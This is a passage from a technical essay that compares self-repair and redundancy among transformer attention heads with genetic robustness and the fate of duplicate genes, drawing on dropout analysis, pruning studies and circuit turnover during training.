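The means for all of these responses exist before the loss. A trained model's weights already determine what every component will do with any input, and a healthy fish already has the molecules that destroy faulty RNA. It is therefore more useful to distinguish the responses by whether the compensating influence is active when nothing is missing. Transcriptional adaptation to a particular mutation is inactive then because the faulty RNA does not yet exist. Head 10.7, however, opposes a copied word whenever an earlier head predicts it, even in an intact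 model.

The method of removal matters in both fields, but for different reasons. Two mutants can lack the same protein and differ in whether they compensate, because a by-product of the damaged gene triggers the compensation. An ablated component leaves no such by-product. Later components receive only the replacement value, so two ablations that supply the same value have the same effect. To see what a gene does without transcriptional adaptation, a geneticist can delete it in a way that leaves no RNA. Changing the kind of ablation does not remove the effect of a counterweight, because any ablation that weakens the core's signal also weakens the opposition to it. The researcher has to hold the later components at their original values or measure their response separately.

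Sequence similarity partly predicts which genes respond in transcriptional adaptation, and weight alignment partly predicts which components respond in Ahmad and colleagues' models. But sequence similarity usually reflects common descent, whereas weight alignment shows only that one component reads another's output. Two components can be strongly connected in this way without resembling each other at all.

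## Whether robustness to lost parts is selected for or a by-product

If a cell or a model could already compensate for a part before losing it, that ability may exist because it protects against such losses, or it may be a by-product of something else the system does. Geneticists have argued over these two explanations since the 1920s, and their arguments also apply well to neural networks.

### Three accounts from genetics

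A trait is genetically robust if mutations change it little. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) sorts explanations for robustness into three groups and traces them to a dispute about dominance. Many organisms carry two copies of each gene, and three founders of population genetics disagreed about why one working copy is often enough.

R. A. Fisher argued that natural selection should favour anything that softens the effects of mutations. Most mutations in a well-adapted organism are harmful, so softening their effects should increase the number of surviving offspring.

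Sewall Wright thought the robustness was intrinsic to how enzymes work. The output of a chain of reactions levels off as any one enzyme becomes more active. Suppose the output is e/(1 + e), where e is the enzyme's activity. Halving the activity cuts the output by a third at e = 1, but by only 9% at e = 9. Selection for high output therefore also makes the output robust, even if mutations play no part in that selection.

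J. B. S. Haldane proposed that cells make more of an enzyme than they usually need, as a safety margin for unusual conditions, so half the amount is still enough when one copy of the gene is broken. de Visser and colleagues call such an explanation congruent, because robustness to mutation is a side effect of robustness to the environment. The main argument for it is that environmental disturbances are so common. In one generation, new mutations typically add only about a thousandth to a hundredth as much variation to a trait as the environment does. Some proteins that protect cells from heat also hide the effects of mutations. For example, extra GroEL, one of these proteins, restored growth in *E. coli* strains that had accumulated harmful mutations.

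Masel and Siegal (2009), in *Robustness*, still listed the same three possibilities, which are hard to tell apart by experiment. Plech, Tomala and colleagues (2017), in *Power provides protection*, exposed 15 yeast strains to a chemical that causes mutations. The strains acquired similar numbers of mutations, but growth suffered more in some than in others. The more tolerant strains had higher expression of genes for producing energy with oxygen. The researchers then made 311 mutants of a laboratory strain overproduce one protein involved in that process. The mutants grew about 2% faster on average, while the growth of cells without the mutations did not change detectably.

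The effect is small, but it shows that buffering doesn't have to involve a spare for any particular gene. Cells need energy anyway, so the simplest reading seems to be that this buffering is a by-product, although the experiment doesn't show why the strains came to differ.

### Why selection for a spare is weak

Suppose mutation breaks gene A with probability u in each generation, and individuals with a broken A leave a fraction s fewer offspring. A spare copy that does nothing else helps only these individuals, so its benefit is

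benefit = (share of individuals with a broken A) × s

Individuals can inherit a broken copy as well as acquire one by new mutation. Each generation, mutation adds about u to the share of individuals with a broken copy, and selection removes a fraction s of that share, so it settles at u/s. The benefit of a backup is then (u/s) × s = u. It doesn't depend on the severity of the damage, s, because selection removes more harmful mutations faster. If every broken copy were new, the share would be u and the benefit would be u × s.

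This is why de Visser and colleagues conclude that the advantage of buffering depends mainly on the mutation rate. If the mutation rate u is one in a million, the spare improves fitness by about one part in a million, and keeping it would cancel that benefit if doing so reduced fitness by any more than that. Chance also outweighs such a small advantage unless the population has more than about 1/u members, here a million. In clonal populations the spare benefits its carriers even less, because it can't spread independently of the genes around it.

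Selection for robustness is stronger when one mechanism buffers many genes against mutations, because their mutation rates add up. The selective advantage of a protein that helps a thousand others fold could be about a thousand times that of a spare copy of a single gene.

### When redundancy lasts

Mutation can also break the spare. Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, consider two genes that do one job equally well. If they mutate at the same rate, one eventually disappears by chance. If one mutates faster, selection removes it. For both to last, there has to be some asymmetry between them or some other source of failure. Krakauer and Nowak give several conditions, partly from a 1997 model by Nowak and three colleagues:

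- One gene does the job less well but also mutates less often.
- Gene B has a job of its own and can also do A's job, though less well. Selection for B's own job maintains the gene, and B can keep its second ability if mutation destroys that ability less often than it destroys A.
- The genes' products sometimes fail during an organism's life even without a mutation. Both genes can last if each mutates less often than the other's product fails.

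Krakauer and Nowak compare the last case to duplicate flight systems in aircraft. It also limits the number of spares. If each copy fails with probability d, an nth copy matters only when the other n − 1 have all failed, which happens with probability dⁿ⁻¹. Selection can maintain it only if this exceeds the mutation rate:

dⁿ⁻¹ > u, or n < 1 + ln u / ln d

With d = 1/100 and u = 1/1,000,000, n must be below 4, so selection can maintain three copies. Selection can therefore maintain a spare because of frequent failures, even where rare mutations would not be enough.

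Redundancy has no visible effect on a healthy individual. Wagner (1997), in *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection*, explains that selection acts through the individual's offspring, fewer of which suffer from harmful mutations. He finds that this slows the decay of redundancy even in small populations. According to Krakauer and Nowak's summary of his work, redundancy increases only if the population size times the mutation rate is above 1, and it increases at a reasonable speed only if that product is well above 1.

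### Populations that drift towards robust genotypes

A population can also become more robust without gaining spare parts. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) models a population in which many genotypes work equally well. These genotypes form a neutral network, in which two genotypes are linked if a single mutation turns one into the other. In the simplest case, all mutations that take a genotype off the network are fatal.

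In one simple network, a central genotype is linked to four others, which have no other links. If the population were spread evenly across the five genotypes, a fifth of it would have the central genotype, and the average individual would have 1.6 neutral neighbours. But the central genotype loses fewer offspring to fatal mutations, so its share grows to a third and the average rises to 2. In general, the principal eigenvector of the matrix of links between genotypes gives the shares, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue is the average number of neutral neighbours.

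This effect requires a varied population. According to *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, theory predicts that a population with mostly one genotype at a time is equally likely to be anywhere on the network of genotypes. A training run also has only one set of weights at a time. Random variation in the updates might still move the weights away from fragile settings, but that would be a different process. Tolerating small weight changes also differs from tolerating a missing head.

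### What ordinary training leaves out

A language model's training loss is

L = average of −log q over the training text

where q is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The model is intact whenever the training program computes q. Two models that make the same predictions when intact therefore have the same loss, even if one fails completely without a certain head and the other hardly changes.

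The calculation for a spare gene gives a benefit of zero when applied to a backup head, because heads don't fail during ordinary training. A head that never affects the intact model's output also has a gradient of zero, so the loss doesn't maintain it. Many training programs include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and would gradually erase such a head, much as mutation erodes an unused gene.

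This supports the remark by Wang and colleagues that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts. They suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. Dropout makes parts fail during training, so training with it can select for redundancy.

### The penalty that dropout adds

Suppose n heads contribute h₁ to hₙ to the logit difference y between the right name and the wrong one. In a simplified form of dropout, the training program removes each head with probability p and divides the outputs of the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average contribution the same. Head i then contributes (1 + εᵢ)hᵢ, where εᵢ has mean 0 and variance p/(1 − p).

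Let ℓ(y) be the loss. For small changes,

ℓ(y + Σεᵢhᵢ) ≈ ℓ(y) + ℓ′(y) Σεᵢhᵢ + ½ ℓ″(y) (Σεᵢhᵢ)²

When we average over the random removals, the middle term vanishes because each εᵢ averages zero. The removals are independent, so only the squares remain in the last term:

average loss ≈ ℓ(y) + ½ ℓ″(y) × p/(1 − p) × Σhᵢ²

The second part, the penalty, grows with Σhᵢ² because the usual loss curves upwards, which makes ℓ″ positive. If y is 3, the sum is 9 when a single head produces all of it and 3 when three heads contribute 1 each. Dropout therefore favours spreading y over several active heads.

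So far we have assumed that heads don't respond to each other. If they do, and the responses are roughly proportional to the change, we can replace hᵢ with Tᵢ, the total change in y per unit change in head i's strength. A later head that compensates for half of every change in head i halves Tᵢ and cuts head i's part of the penalty to a quarter. So dropout can favour self-repair as well as sharing work among heads, and a backup head may be useful even if it normally contributes nothing.

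The formula is only a rough guide when the lost head supplies most of the logit, and real dropout usually removes individual numbers inside the network rather than whole heads. But dropout still gives self-repair a benefit that it lacks in ordinary training.

### Compensation without dropout

The Chinchilla model compensated strongly for lost parts even though it was trained without dropout or the related method of skipping whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but they had no matching model trained with dropout, so we can't tell whether dropout would have increased the effect. Dropout may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

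There is also no sign that dropout produces the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured. The two model families without this opposition, GPT-2 and Phi, both use dropout.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that a "natural dropout" may occur during training. Gradient descent might occasionally break one component while improving something else, and a network that could tolerate this would do better. The hydra effect would then be useful during training even if it served no purpose in the finished model. They emphasise that this is a conjecture.

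In a population, fragile individuals leave fewer offspring than robust ones, but a training run has no second network to take over when the first one breaks. Selection for robustness could more plausibly happen within a single network. When one head breaks, the loss rises and gradient descent trains other heads to do its work. If the first head later recovers, the others may keep some of what they learned.

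The backup would then have to survive until the next break. Krakauer and Nowak's condition for failures during an organism's life suggests that breaks have to be frequent compared with the rate at which further training erases the backup. Judging the conjecture requires knowing both rates. The rate of breaks is set by design in dropout, but has to be measured in natural dropout.

### Backup heads with other jobs

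Ordinary training can maintain a backup head if that head is also useful on other inputs. This resembles the second of Krakauer and Nowak's conditions, in which gene B survives because of its own job and can also do gene A's. Although the loss is never computed with the name movers removed, it does cover all the other text on which the backup heads contribute.

de Visser and colleagues suggest a way to recognise robustness that evolved for protection. Finding a buffering mechanism with no other function, or one that is even costly, would be excellent evidence that selection favoured the buffering itself or a similar protection against the environment. They point out that heat-shock proteins are a less clear case than they seem, because these proteins often do vital work in unstressed cells too.

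The backup heads in GPT-2 small don't meet this standard, since some of them also copy names when nothing is missing. We therefore don't need a special pressure to explain why these heads can copy names, but we still have to explain why they copy less when the name movers are present.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. They became more cautious after finding that the final normalisation alone could produce some of the repair. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, so they warn that other cases may also be uninteresting side effects.

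Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this view, each layer receives a rough guess at the next token and reduces its error, instead of carrying out one step of a long fixed procedure. Several heads can do the same task, so a later head does it if an earlier one has not, as they proposed for the backup heads. Compensation would then be a by-product of how the network normally works, and could arise even if the network never lost a head in training.

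The training loss gives a reason why a head might hold back once others have done the task. Suppose that "Mary" follows a certain type of context with frequency t, and that the model gives it probability q. If we raise the logit of "Mary" slightly, the average loss changes at the rate

q − t

If t is 0.5 and earlier heads have raised q to only 0.2, more copying lowers the loss until q reaches 0.5, after which it raises the loss. A later head therefore helps the intact model if it copies less when the prediction is already strong. Ablating the earlier heads lowers q, so the later head copies more, as it would on any other text where the prediction was still weak.

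This is what de Visser and colleagues call an intrinsic account, and their example is an enzyme controlled by feedback from its end product. The account fits the negative heads well, since they respond to a prediction already in the residual stream. The fit is weaker for the backup heads because most of them respond to some other, unidentified part of the name movers' output, which might indicate that the work is done.

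There is some evidence for such signals. Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less. The contribution of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium fell in proportion to the amount added, as we would expect if its output also indicated that the task was complete. Other research shows that models build up their predictions gradually and can remain fairly accurate without their last layer.

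But Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contributed more when they received their own output, and others that behaved in both ways. If a later head contributed more in response to an earlier head's output, ablating the earlier head would make the later one contribute less, which is the opposite of self-repair. Without knowing how common each type is, we can't treat the heads that contributed less as strong support for the hypothesis.

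Some tasks also require several different steps in order. In the Mary-and-John sentence, the S-inhibition heads depend on the signal about the repeated name to steer the name movers, and a later layer can't easily redo the whole sequence. Rushing and Nanda suggest that basic tasks such as finding the previous token may have dedicated heads, and that complex ones may be too demanding to repeat. So iterative inference explains the last steps of a prediction better than the earlier steps that prepare for them. Researchers have also measured most of the self-repair in those last steps.

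### Recovery from corrupted inputs

A congruent account of self-repair would be that models learn to cope with damaged text and that the same ability helps them cope with missing components. Web text contains spelling mistakes, missing words and irrelevant passages, so damaged text affects the ordinary loss, unlike a missing head.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested whether models trained only on clean inputs can recover from corrupted ones. They trained two small attention-only transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, on arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. They then corrupted between 10% and 90% of the positions, for example by replacing numbers, and found that the models often still predicted the correct next number.

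The researchers also restored the clean activations at chosen positions to see where the corruption mattered. In the first layer of the larger model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring clean positions had more effect, and near the output almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction.

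Recovery did not appear to depend on the heads of any one layer. When Garg and Beck ablated four, six or all eight heads in a layer, accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over layers, stayed close to its previous level. That average could hide one layer that matters a great deal, and the result doesn't show whether later heads changed what they did. Garg and Beck describe their subject as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

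The results give the congruent account little support, because it requires training on damaged inputs to produce the robustness, and these models were trained only on clean ones. Their recovery was itself a by-product, perhaps because a regular sequence repeats the same information many times. In 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, any two neighbouring numbers give the step. A model that combines evidence from many positions can tolerate losing some of it without having learned a separate repair procedure.

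Garg and Beck also studied five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which recovered from missing, replaced and misspelled words. These models may well have learned from damaged text, but their training data included so much else that we can't isolate the effect of the damaged text.

Training the small model further on moderately corrupted sequences raised the level of corruption at which it still reached 50% accuracy from 40% to 90%, with no measurable loss on clean sequences. A better test would be to measure self-repair before and after this training. If robustness to corrupted inputs and robustness to missing heads have a common cause, the training should also increase self-repair after an ablation.

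### A training comparison that could decide

To test whether robustness is selected for or a by-product, researchers could train small models from the same starting weights on the same clean sequences in the same order, varying only the disruption during training. One model would train without disruption, another would lose whole heads at random, and a third would keep all its heads but receive corrupted inputs. They would repeat this from several sets of starting weights, because models can repair themselves by different means even when they learn from the same text.

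| Training | If self-repair is an adaptation to missing heads | If it is a by-product of prediction | If it is a side effect of robustness to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | Little self-repair | Considerable self-repair | Little self-repair |
| Random heads removed | Much more | About the same | Little change |
| Inputs corrupted | Little change | About the same | Much more |

To test how dropout affects self-repair, researchers would have to compare models that predict equally well when intact, remove the same amount of signal from each, and measure normalisation, reduced suppression and new activity separately. Otherwise, dropout might seem to reduce self-repair only because it spreads the work across heads so evenly that no head has much direct effect to repair.

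More than one account could be right. Self-repair in the undamaged version would show how much arises without deliberate damage, and the increase in each of the other versions would show how much that kind of damage adds. The Chinchilla result suggests that considerable self-repair arises without deliberate damage, but natural dropout could be responsible for part of it. Researchers could check this by saving the undamaged model's weights frequently and recording when a head stops working. They could also train a version in which they undo every update that breaks a head. If self-repair developed just as strongly, natural dropout would not be the cause.

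## The fates of duplicate genes and of redundant heads

Two parts that can replace each other may later lose that ability. Most duplicated genes lose it, and geneticists have measured how fast. Attention heads can also stop overlapping in function during training, although for different reasons.

### Loss or a new function

In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno argued that duplication frees one copy of a gene from selection. *Complexity of Gene Expression Evolution after Duplication* summarises his reasoning. As long as one copy does the job, mutations can accumulate in the other without harming the organism. Mutations destroy functions far more often than they create them, so one copy usually stops working. Occasionally a mutation gives that copy a useful new function before it fails, and selection then preserves both genes.

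The outcome depends on which kind of mutation spreads first. Krakauer and Nowak give a formula, derived by Walsh, for the probability that the new function does:

P(new function) = 1 / (1 + (1 − e^(−S)) / (ρS))

Here ρ is the rate of mutations that create the new function divided by the rate of those that silence the copy. S is four times the effective population size multiplied by the new function's fitness advantage. If ρ is 1/10,000 and S is 100, the probability is about 1%. It reaches 50% only when S is 10,000. Even strong selection usually fails to preserve the copy, because it can't act until the right mutation appears.

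### Dividing the old functions

*Tissue-specific differential induction of duplicated fatty acid-binding protein genes* reports that more duplicates survive than Ohno's account predicts. In 1999 Force and colleagues proposed that both copies can also survive by dividing the original gene's functions between them, a process called subfunctionalisation.

The proposal relies on regulatory elements, stretches of DNA that control in which tissues and when a gene is active. Suppose a gene has one element for the liver and one for the brain.

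| Event | Elements left in copy A | Elements left in copy B | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Liver, brain | Liver, brain | Either copy is enough |
| A mutation destroys A's liver element | Brain | Liver, brain | No harm, but only B now serves the liver |
| A mutation destroys B's brain element | Brain | Liver | No harm, but the organism now needs both copies |

If the last mutation had instead destroyed A's brain element, A would have had no function left. If it had destroyed B's liver element, no copy would have worked in the liver, and selection would have removed the mutation.

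A mutation can also break a copy's coding region, which disables the whole copy at once. Let r be the mutation rate for each element and c the rate for the coding region. The first mutation hits an element with probability 2r/(2r + c). The next harmless one divides the functions only if it hits the intact copy's version of the element that both copies still have (B's brain element in the table). This happens with probability r/(2r + c), so

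P(division) = 2r² / (2r + c)²

This probability is 1/2 if the coding region never mutates and 2/9 if it mutates as often as each element. Neither copy has to gain a new function, because selection only has to preserve what the original gene already did.

The mouse genes *Hoxa1* and *Hoxb1* are perhaps the best-studied example, according to *The limits of subfunctionalization*. They help determine the identity of two different segments of the developing hindbrain. Broader evidence comes from fish. In *Comparative genomics using Fugu reveals insights into regulatory subfunctionalization*, Woolfe and Elgar (2007) compared more than 800 conserved stretches of non-coding DNA near duplicated genes. The paralogs had kept and lost these stretches in a pattern that suggests divided functions.

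The division can leave some overlap. Krakauer and Nowak describe a case with three regulatory elements, in which one copy keeps α and γ and the other keeps α and β. Selection preserves both genes because each has an element the other lacks, but they remain redundant wherever α controls expression. This overlap can last a long time because α may be a small target for mutations, but one copy is likely to lose it eventually.

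### Keeping both copies for dosage

An organism may also need the extra product. Cells carry many copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that builds proteins, and a single copy could not supply enough.

Sometimes the ratio of gene products matters more than their amounts. Suppose two proteins bind each other one to one. Duplicating only one of their genes leaves a surplus of that protein, but duplicating the whole genome keeps the ratio. Losing one copy afterwards would upset that ratio, so selection may keep all four genes. *Duplicate and die* (2000) gives this as one reason more duplicates may survive after a whole-genome duplication.

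An organism uses the gene copies it keeps for dosage rather than holding them as idle spares. *Single-cell imaging of protein dynamics of paralogs reveals sources of gene retention* nevertheless groups dosage with backup as one of three main routes by which paralogs persist, alongside division of function and new functions. Knocking out one copy doesn't easily distinguish dosage from backup, because in both cases the remaining copy continues to do the same job.

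### How long the overlap lasts

*The evolutionary fate and consequences of duplicate genes* (Lynch and Conery, 2000) estimates from the genomes of several organisms that a gene duplicates about once every 100 million years on average, and that mutations silence the vast majority of duplicates within a few million years. Selection on duplicates is relaxed early on and becomes considerably stronger for those that survive.

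Later estimates put the average half-life of a duplicate at about 4 million years. At that rate, about 3% would remain after 20 million years. If the rates stayed constant, a genome of 5,000 genes would gain about 50 duplicates per million years and contain roughly 290 at any time. So a genome can contain many redundant pairs even though few last.

Duplicate genes can lose their buffering while both genes survive. Li and colleagues detected buffering in only 42 of their 228 yeast pairs from small-scale duplications. Ten of the 42 were young enough to be dated by counting mutations that leave the protein unchanged. Among these, older pairs showed weaker buffering, and age accounted for about 72% of the variation in its strength. This sample is small and leaves out young pairs that had already lost their buffering. The other 32 buffering pairs were ancient, and Li and colleagues think selection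 preserved their overlap.

Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis*, measured this partial overlap by deleting a third gene along with both paralogs. If a yeast cell tolerates losing gene C together with either paralog, but grows very poorly without all three, the paralogs must share a function that matters when C is missing. By comparing triple deletions with double deletions, they distinguished pairs with largely separate functions from pairs that still overlapped considerably.

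The University of Minnesota's *When two are better than one* (2020) attributes the lasting pairs to "functional and structural entanglement". For example, if the same region of a protein serves two functions, a mutation can't easily remove one function and leave the other intact. This makes it hard for the paralogs to divide the functions between them, and some overlap can persist without being useful as a backup.

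### Heads that stop overlapping

Ordinary training has no close equivalent of the random mutations that silence a spare gene. Gradient descent adjusts both heads as long as both affect the output. One head may still end up doing nearly all of a shared task, or the two may specialise in different parts of it.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, followed two heads through the training of Pythia-14M, which has only 24 heads. They studied how the model distinguishes the meanings of a word in different contexts, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between the model's vectors for the word in the two contexts predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

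Around the time this prediction improved, two heads in the third layer, 3.1 and 3.2 (counting from one), learned to attend from "lamb" to the word before it. Rivière and Trott ablated them at each of 154 training checkpoints by zeroing the matrices that determine where they attend. The heads could still copy information, but could no longer select it in the usual way.

At training step 2,000 of 143,000, ablating heads 3.1 and 3.2 together did much more damage to the third layer's vectors than ablating either one alone. By the end of training, ablating 3.2 alone did nearly as much damage as ablating both, so 3.1 no longer compensated for the loss of 3.2 on these sentences.

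We can't be as sure that the heads backed each other up early on. The joint damage would have to exceed the sum of the separate effects to show backup, but Rivière and Trott compare it only with each effect individually.

The heads also developed different abilities. In phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.1 still attended to "friendly", while 3.2 mostly attended to the word immediately before "lamb". When the adjective comes directly before the noun, both patterns lead to the adjective. This resembles the way duplicate genes divide the original gene's functions, but Rivière and Trott ran the ablations only on phrases with adjacent words, so we don't know whether the model relies on 3.1 for longer phrases.

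Random starting weights affect where such a head develops. In nine training runs of the same model, the head that attended most strongly to the informative word was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. It developed at about the same time in every run.

A mathematical model of training suggests that surplus heads can do harm. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a single attention layer and finds that its heads specialise in stages. Redundant heads add variance that persists unless the formula that normalises the attention weights suppresses it. But in other models, which learn a regression task from examples in their input, redundant components eventually do no harm. The analysed layer also has no residual stream, so later components can't correct the surplus heads' output.

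Heads with the same label may do different parts of one job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* compared ablating a model's five strongest induction heads with ablating a larger group of heads, called a community. In four models, the effect of ablating only the five heads plus the effect of ablating only the rest of the community came to well over the effect of ablating the whole community. Mutual backup would make the sum smaller than the joint effect, so the result looks more like two genes in one chain of reactions. However, two large separate effects would have to add up to more than the joint effect, because an ablation can't remove much more than the model's whole ability to use repetition. Neither set could fully replace the other, but they may still have overlapped somewhat in function.

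### Exact copies in the same position

The comparison with gene duplication is closest when engineers copy part of a network. Net2Net, which Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced in 2015, can widen a trained layer without changing what the network computes. It copies a unit along with its incoming weights and splits the outgoing weights between the copies.

Suppose a unit multiplies its input x by w and then by an outgoing weight v. After copying, the network computes

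y = v₁w₁x + v₂w₂x

and training minimises the loss ½(y − t)², where t is the right answer. The gradients for copy i are

∂loss/∂wᵢ = (y − t) × vᵢ × x

∂loss/∂vᵢ = (y − t) × wᵢ × x

If the copies have the same weights, they receive the same gradients. In this example, x = 1, t = 3, and the original unit has w = 2 and v = 1. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.1, first with v split evenly and then unevenly.

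| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, before | w = 2, v = 0.5 | w = 2, v = 0.5 |
| Even split, after | w = 2.05, v = 0.7 | w = 2.05, v = 0.7 |
| Uneven split, before | w = 2, v = 0.6 | w = 2, v = 0.4 |
| Uneven split, after | w = 2.06, v = 0.8 | w = 2.04, v = 0.6 |

Both splits give the same output, y = 2, before the update. But with the even split, the copies receive identical updates at every step and never diverge. The same is true of two copies of an attention head in one layer if the rest of the network treats their outputs identically. They diverge only if something breaks the symmetry, such as an uneven split, noise in one copy's weights or dropout that removes only one of them.

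Gene copies need no such intervention because a mutation normally changes one copy and leaves the other unchanged. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* points out that the main models of duplicate genes also assume that a mutation in one copy doesn't affect the other's function. Units in a network are less independent because the gradients of both copies contain the same error, y − t. An improvement in one copy therefore reduces the pressure on the other to change.

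Training continues to adjust both units, so this example has no equivalent of Ohno's freed copy. Weight decay doesn't favour losing one of the units, because the smallest sum of squared weights that gives v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ a positive value k is 2k, whether one unit produces all of k or the two share it.

When a head's contribution is split evenly between two copies, each provides half, so removing one halves the total unless another part of the model responds. Neither copy is therefore a complete spare, and in this respect they resemble duplicate genes that an organism keeps for dosage.

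Engineers also turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying an MLP layer several times and adding a router, which sends each token to only one or a few of the copies. The copies would stay identical if they all processed every token with equal weight, but the router can send them different tokens, which gives them different gradients and allows them to specialise. This resembles the division of functions between duplicate genes, but it doesn't require one copy to lose an ability before another becomes necessary.

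### Copies in different layers

When engineers enlarge a model by duplicating whole layers (sometimes called stacking), the later copy reads a residual stream that already includes the earlier copy's output. The two copies therefore normally receive different gradients, even if they start with identical weights.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, traced what happened to such copies. Their model started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating the middle four, after which the copies trained independently. For example, a model with layers 0 to 7 became

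0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

where the numbers show which old layer supplied the weights. The researchers scored each head on repeated sequences of random tokens by how much attention it paid to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Induction heads score highly on this test.

The 12 highest-scoring heads in the finished model came from only four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the 12 came from two heads that had scored highly before the first duplication. Strong induction heads were spaced at multiples of four layers in this model, but not in a comparable model trained at full depth from the start.

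Each duplication copies one version of every original layer, so every original head ends up with nine versions, including the original. The two early induction heads therefore had 18 versions in total, and ten were among the final 12. At least one of the other eight also kept a high score. Many copies evidently retained the behaviour after they were free to diverge, but we can't tell how many lost it from a list of the strongest heads.

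The other two heads in the top 12 scored poorly at first and developed the behaviour later. This resembles gaining a new function, except that other heads in the model already performed that function.

The results were less concentrated for function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The 12 strongest came from eight original heads, and two of those eight accounted for six of the 12.

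Duplicating layers also disrupted the model. Early duplications lowered the induction scores, which recovered quickly with further training. An exact copy of a layer does not do exactly the same job in a new position, because its input has changed.

When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the induction heads, the grown model lost more of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt than the ordinary model did, even though it had more copies. It also lost more of its advantage in predicting later tokens. This suggests that the copies were contributing to the output rather than serving as spares. Because the researchers ablated the heads in groups, the results don't show whether one copy can make up for the loss of another. They also trained only one 3-billion-parameter model of each type, so the heads might divide the work differently in another run.

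### Pruning heads without retraining

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel et al., 2019) drew attention to how many heads a trained transformer can do without. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews this and later work and concludes that a few heads are critical while most are dispensable. Some of the dispensable heads had clear attention patterns, and some of the critical ones had patterns that were hard to interpret.

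Ranking heads by pruning each one separately can be misleading, because two heads that can each do a job alone both appear useless. The review describes a procedure that addresses this by removing the least important head, measuring the others again and repeating.

Removing a head without harm also doesn't show that the head was redundant, since it may do something the test doesn't measure. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports an example in Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads. Ablating a community of 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of the model's benefit from repeated text, while ablating 443 heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%. The model could lose 43% of its heads with little effect on this test, probably because most of them weren't involved.

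The community itself had little spare capacity. Removing another set of heads, chosen to match the community's distribution across layers and including 222 of its members, eliminated 90.5% of the benefit. Heads outside the community seemed to matter little, so losing about half of the community was probably almost as harmful as losing all of it.

Larger models may depend less on any particular head. Rivière and Trott ablated six heads in Pythia-410M that attended to the informative word in several kinds of phrase. The effect on performance was about 30 times smaller than in Pythia-14M, and was undetectable in the best-performing layer. Because the larger model has 16 times as many heads, they suggest that some have overlapping functions. But they selected the six heads based on where those heads attended, and the model may not have relied on them much for this task.

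How redundant heads appear also depends on which output is measured. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) ablated nine heads in Pythia-1B and found that the correct token's logit fell by 3.00, while the overall loss barely changed. The logit fell by about 60 times as much as the loss changed, compared with about 3.4 times in an OLMo model. The paper attributes this to later components that reconstruct the output.

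But the loss depends on the differences between logits, not on their absolute values. If the ablation had lowered every token's logit by 3, the loss would not have changed even if nothing had compensated. Measuring the correct token's logit relative to its closest competitors' logits would help distinguish such a uniform shift from reconstruction.

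## Functions that outlast the heads performing them

Sometimes a head stops performing a function and another head takes over, while the model's behaviour hardly changes. This process, called turnover, happens over billions of tokens of training, unlike self-repair. In Pythia-14M, one of two overlapping heads kept performing their shared function, while the other stopped compensating for the first head's loss.

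### Name movers in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, for each of four tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They also scored the heads in each circuit on functions such as copying a name.

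In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens. It abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, with 90% of training left, but the model could still do the task. Something similar happened with successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main one, head 5.9, weakened towards the end of training just as head 11.0 grew stronger.

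Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the model's method had changed along with its heads. For the last step of the Mary-and-John circuit, they divided the direct effect of the name movers and copy suppression heads by that of all heads. The ratio stayed above 70% after the circuit had formed, and similar scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50%. No score shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Because the researchers identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, the scores show stability in the types of head rather than in particular heads.

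### Heads that leave and heads that join

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. Each test sequence of random tokens contained a pair of tokens and later repeated the first, so that the model should predict the second. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the second token was at least 50 times its attention to a typical position.

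To compare the earliest set of induction heads with the final set, Xu used the Jaccard measure:

overlap = (number of heads in both sets) ÷ (number of heads in at least one set)

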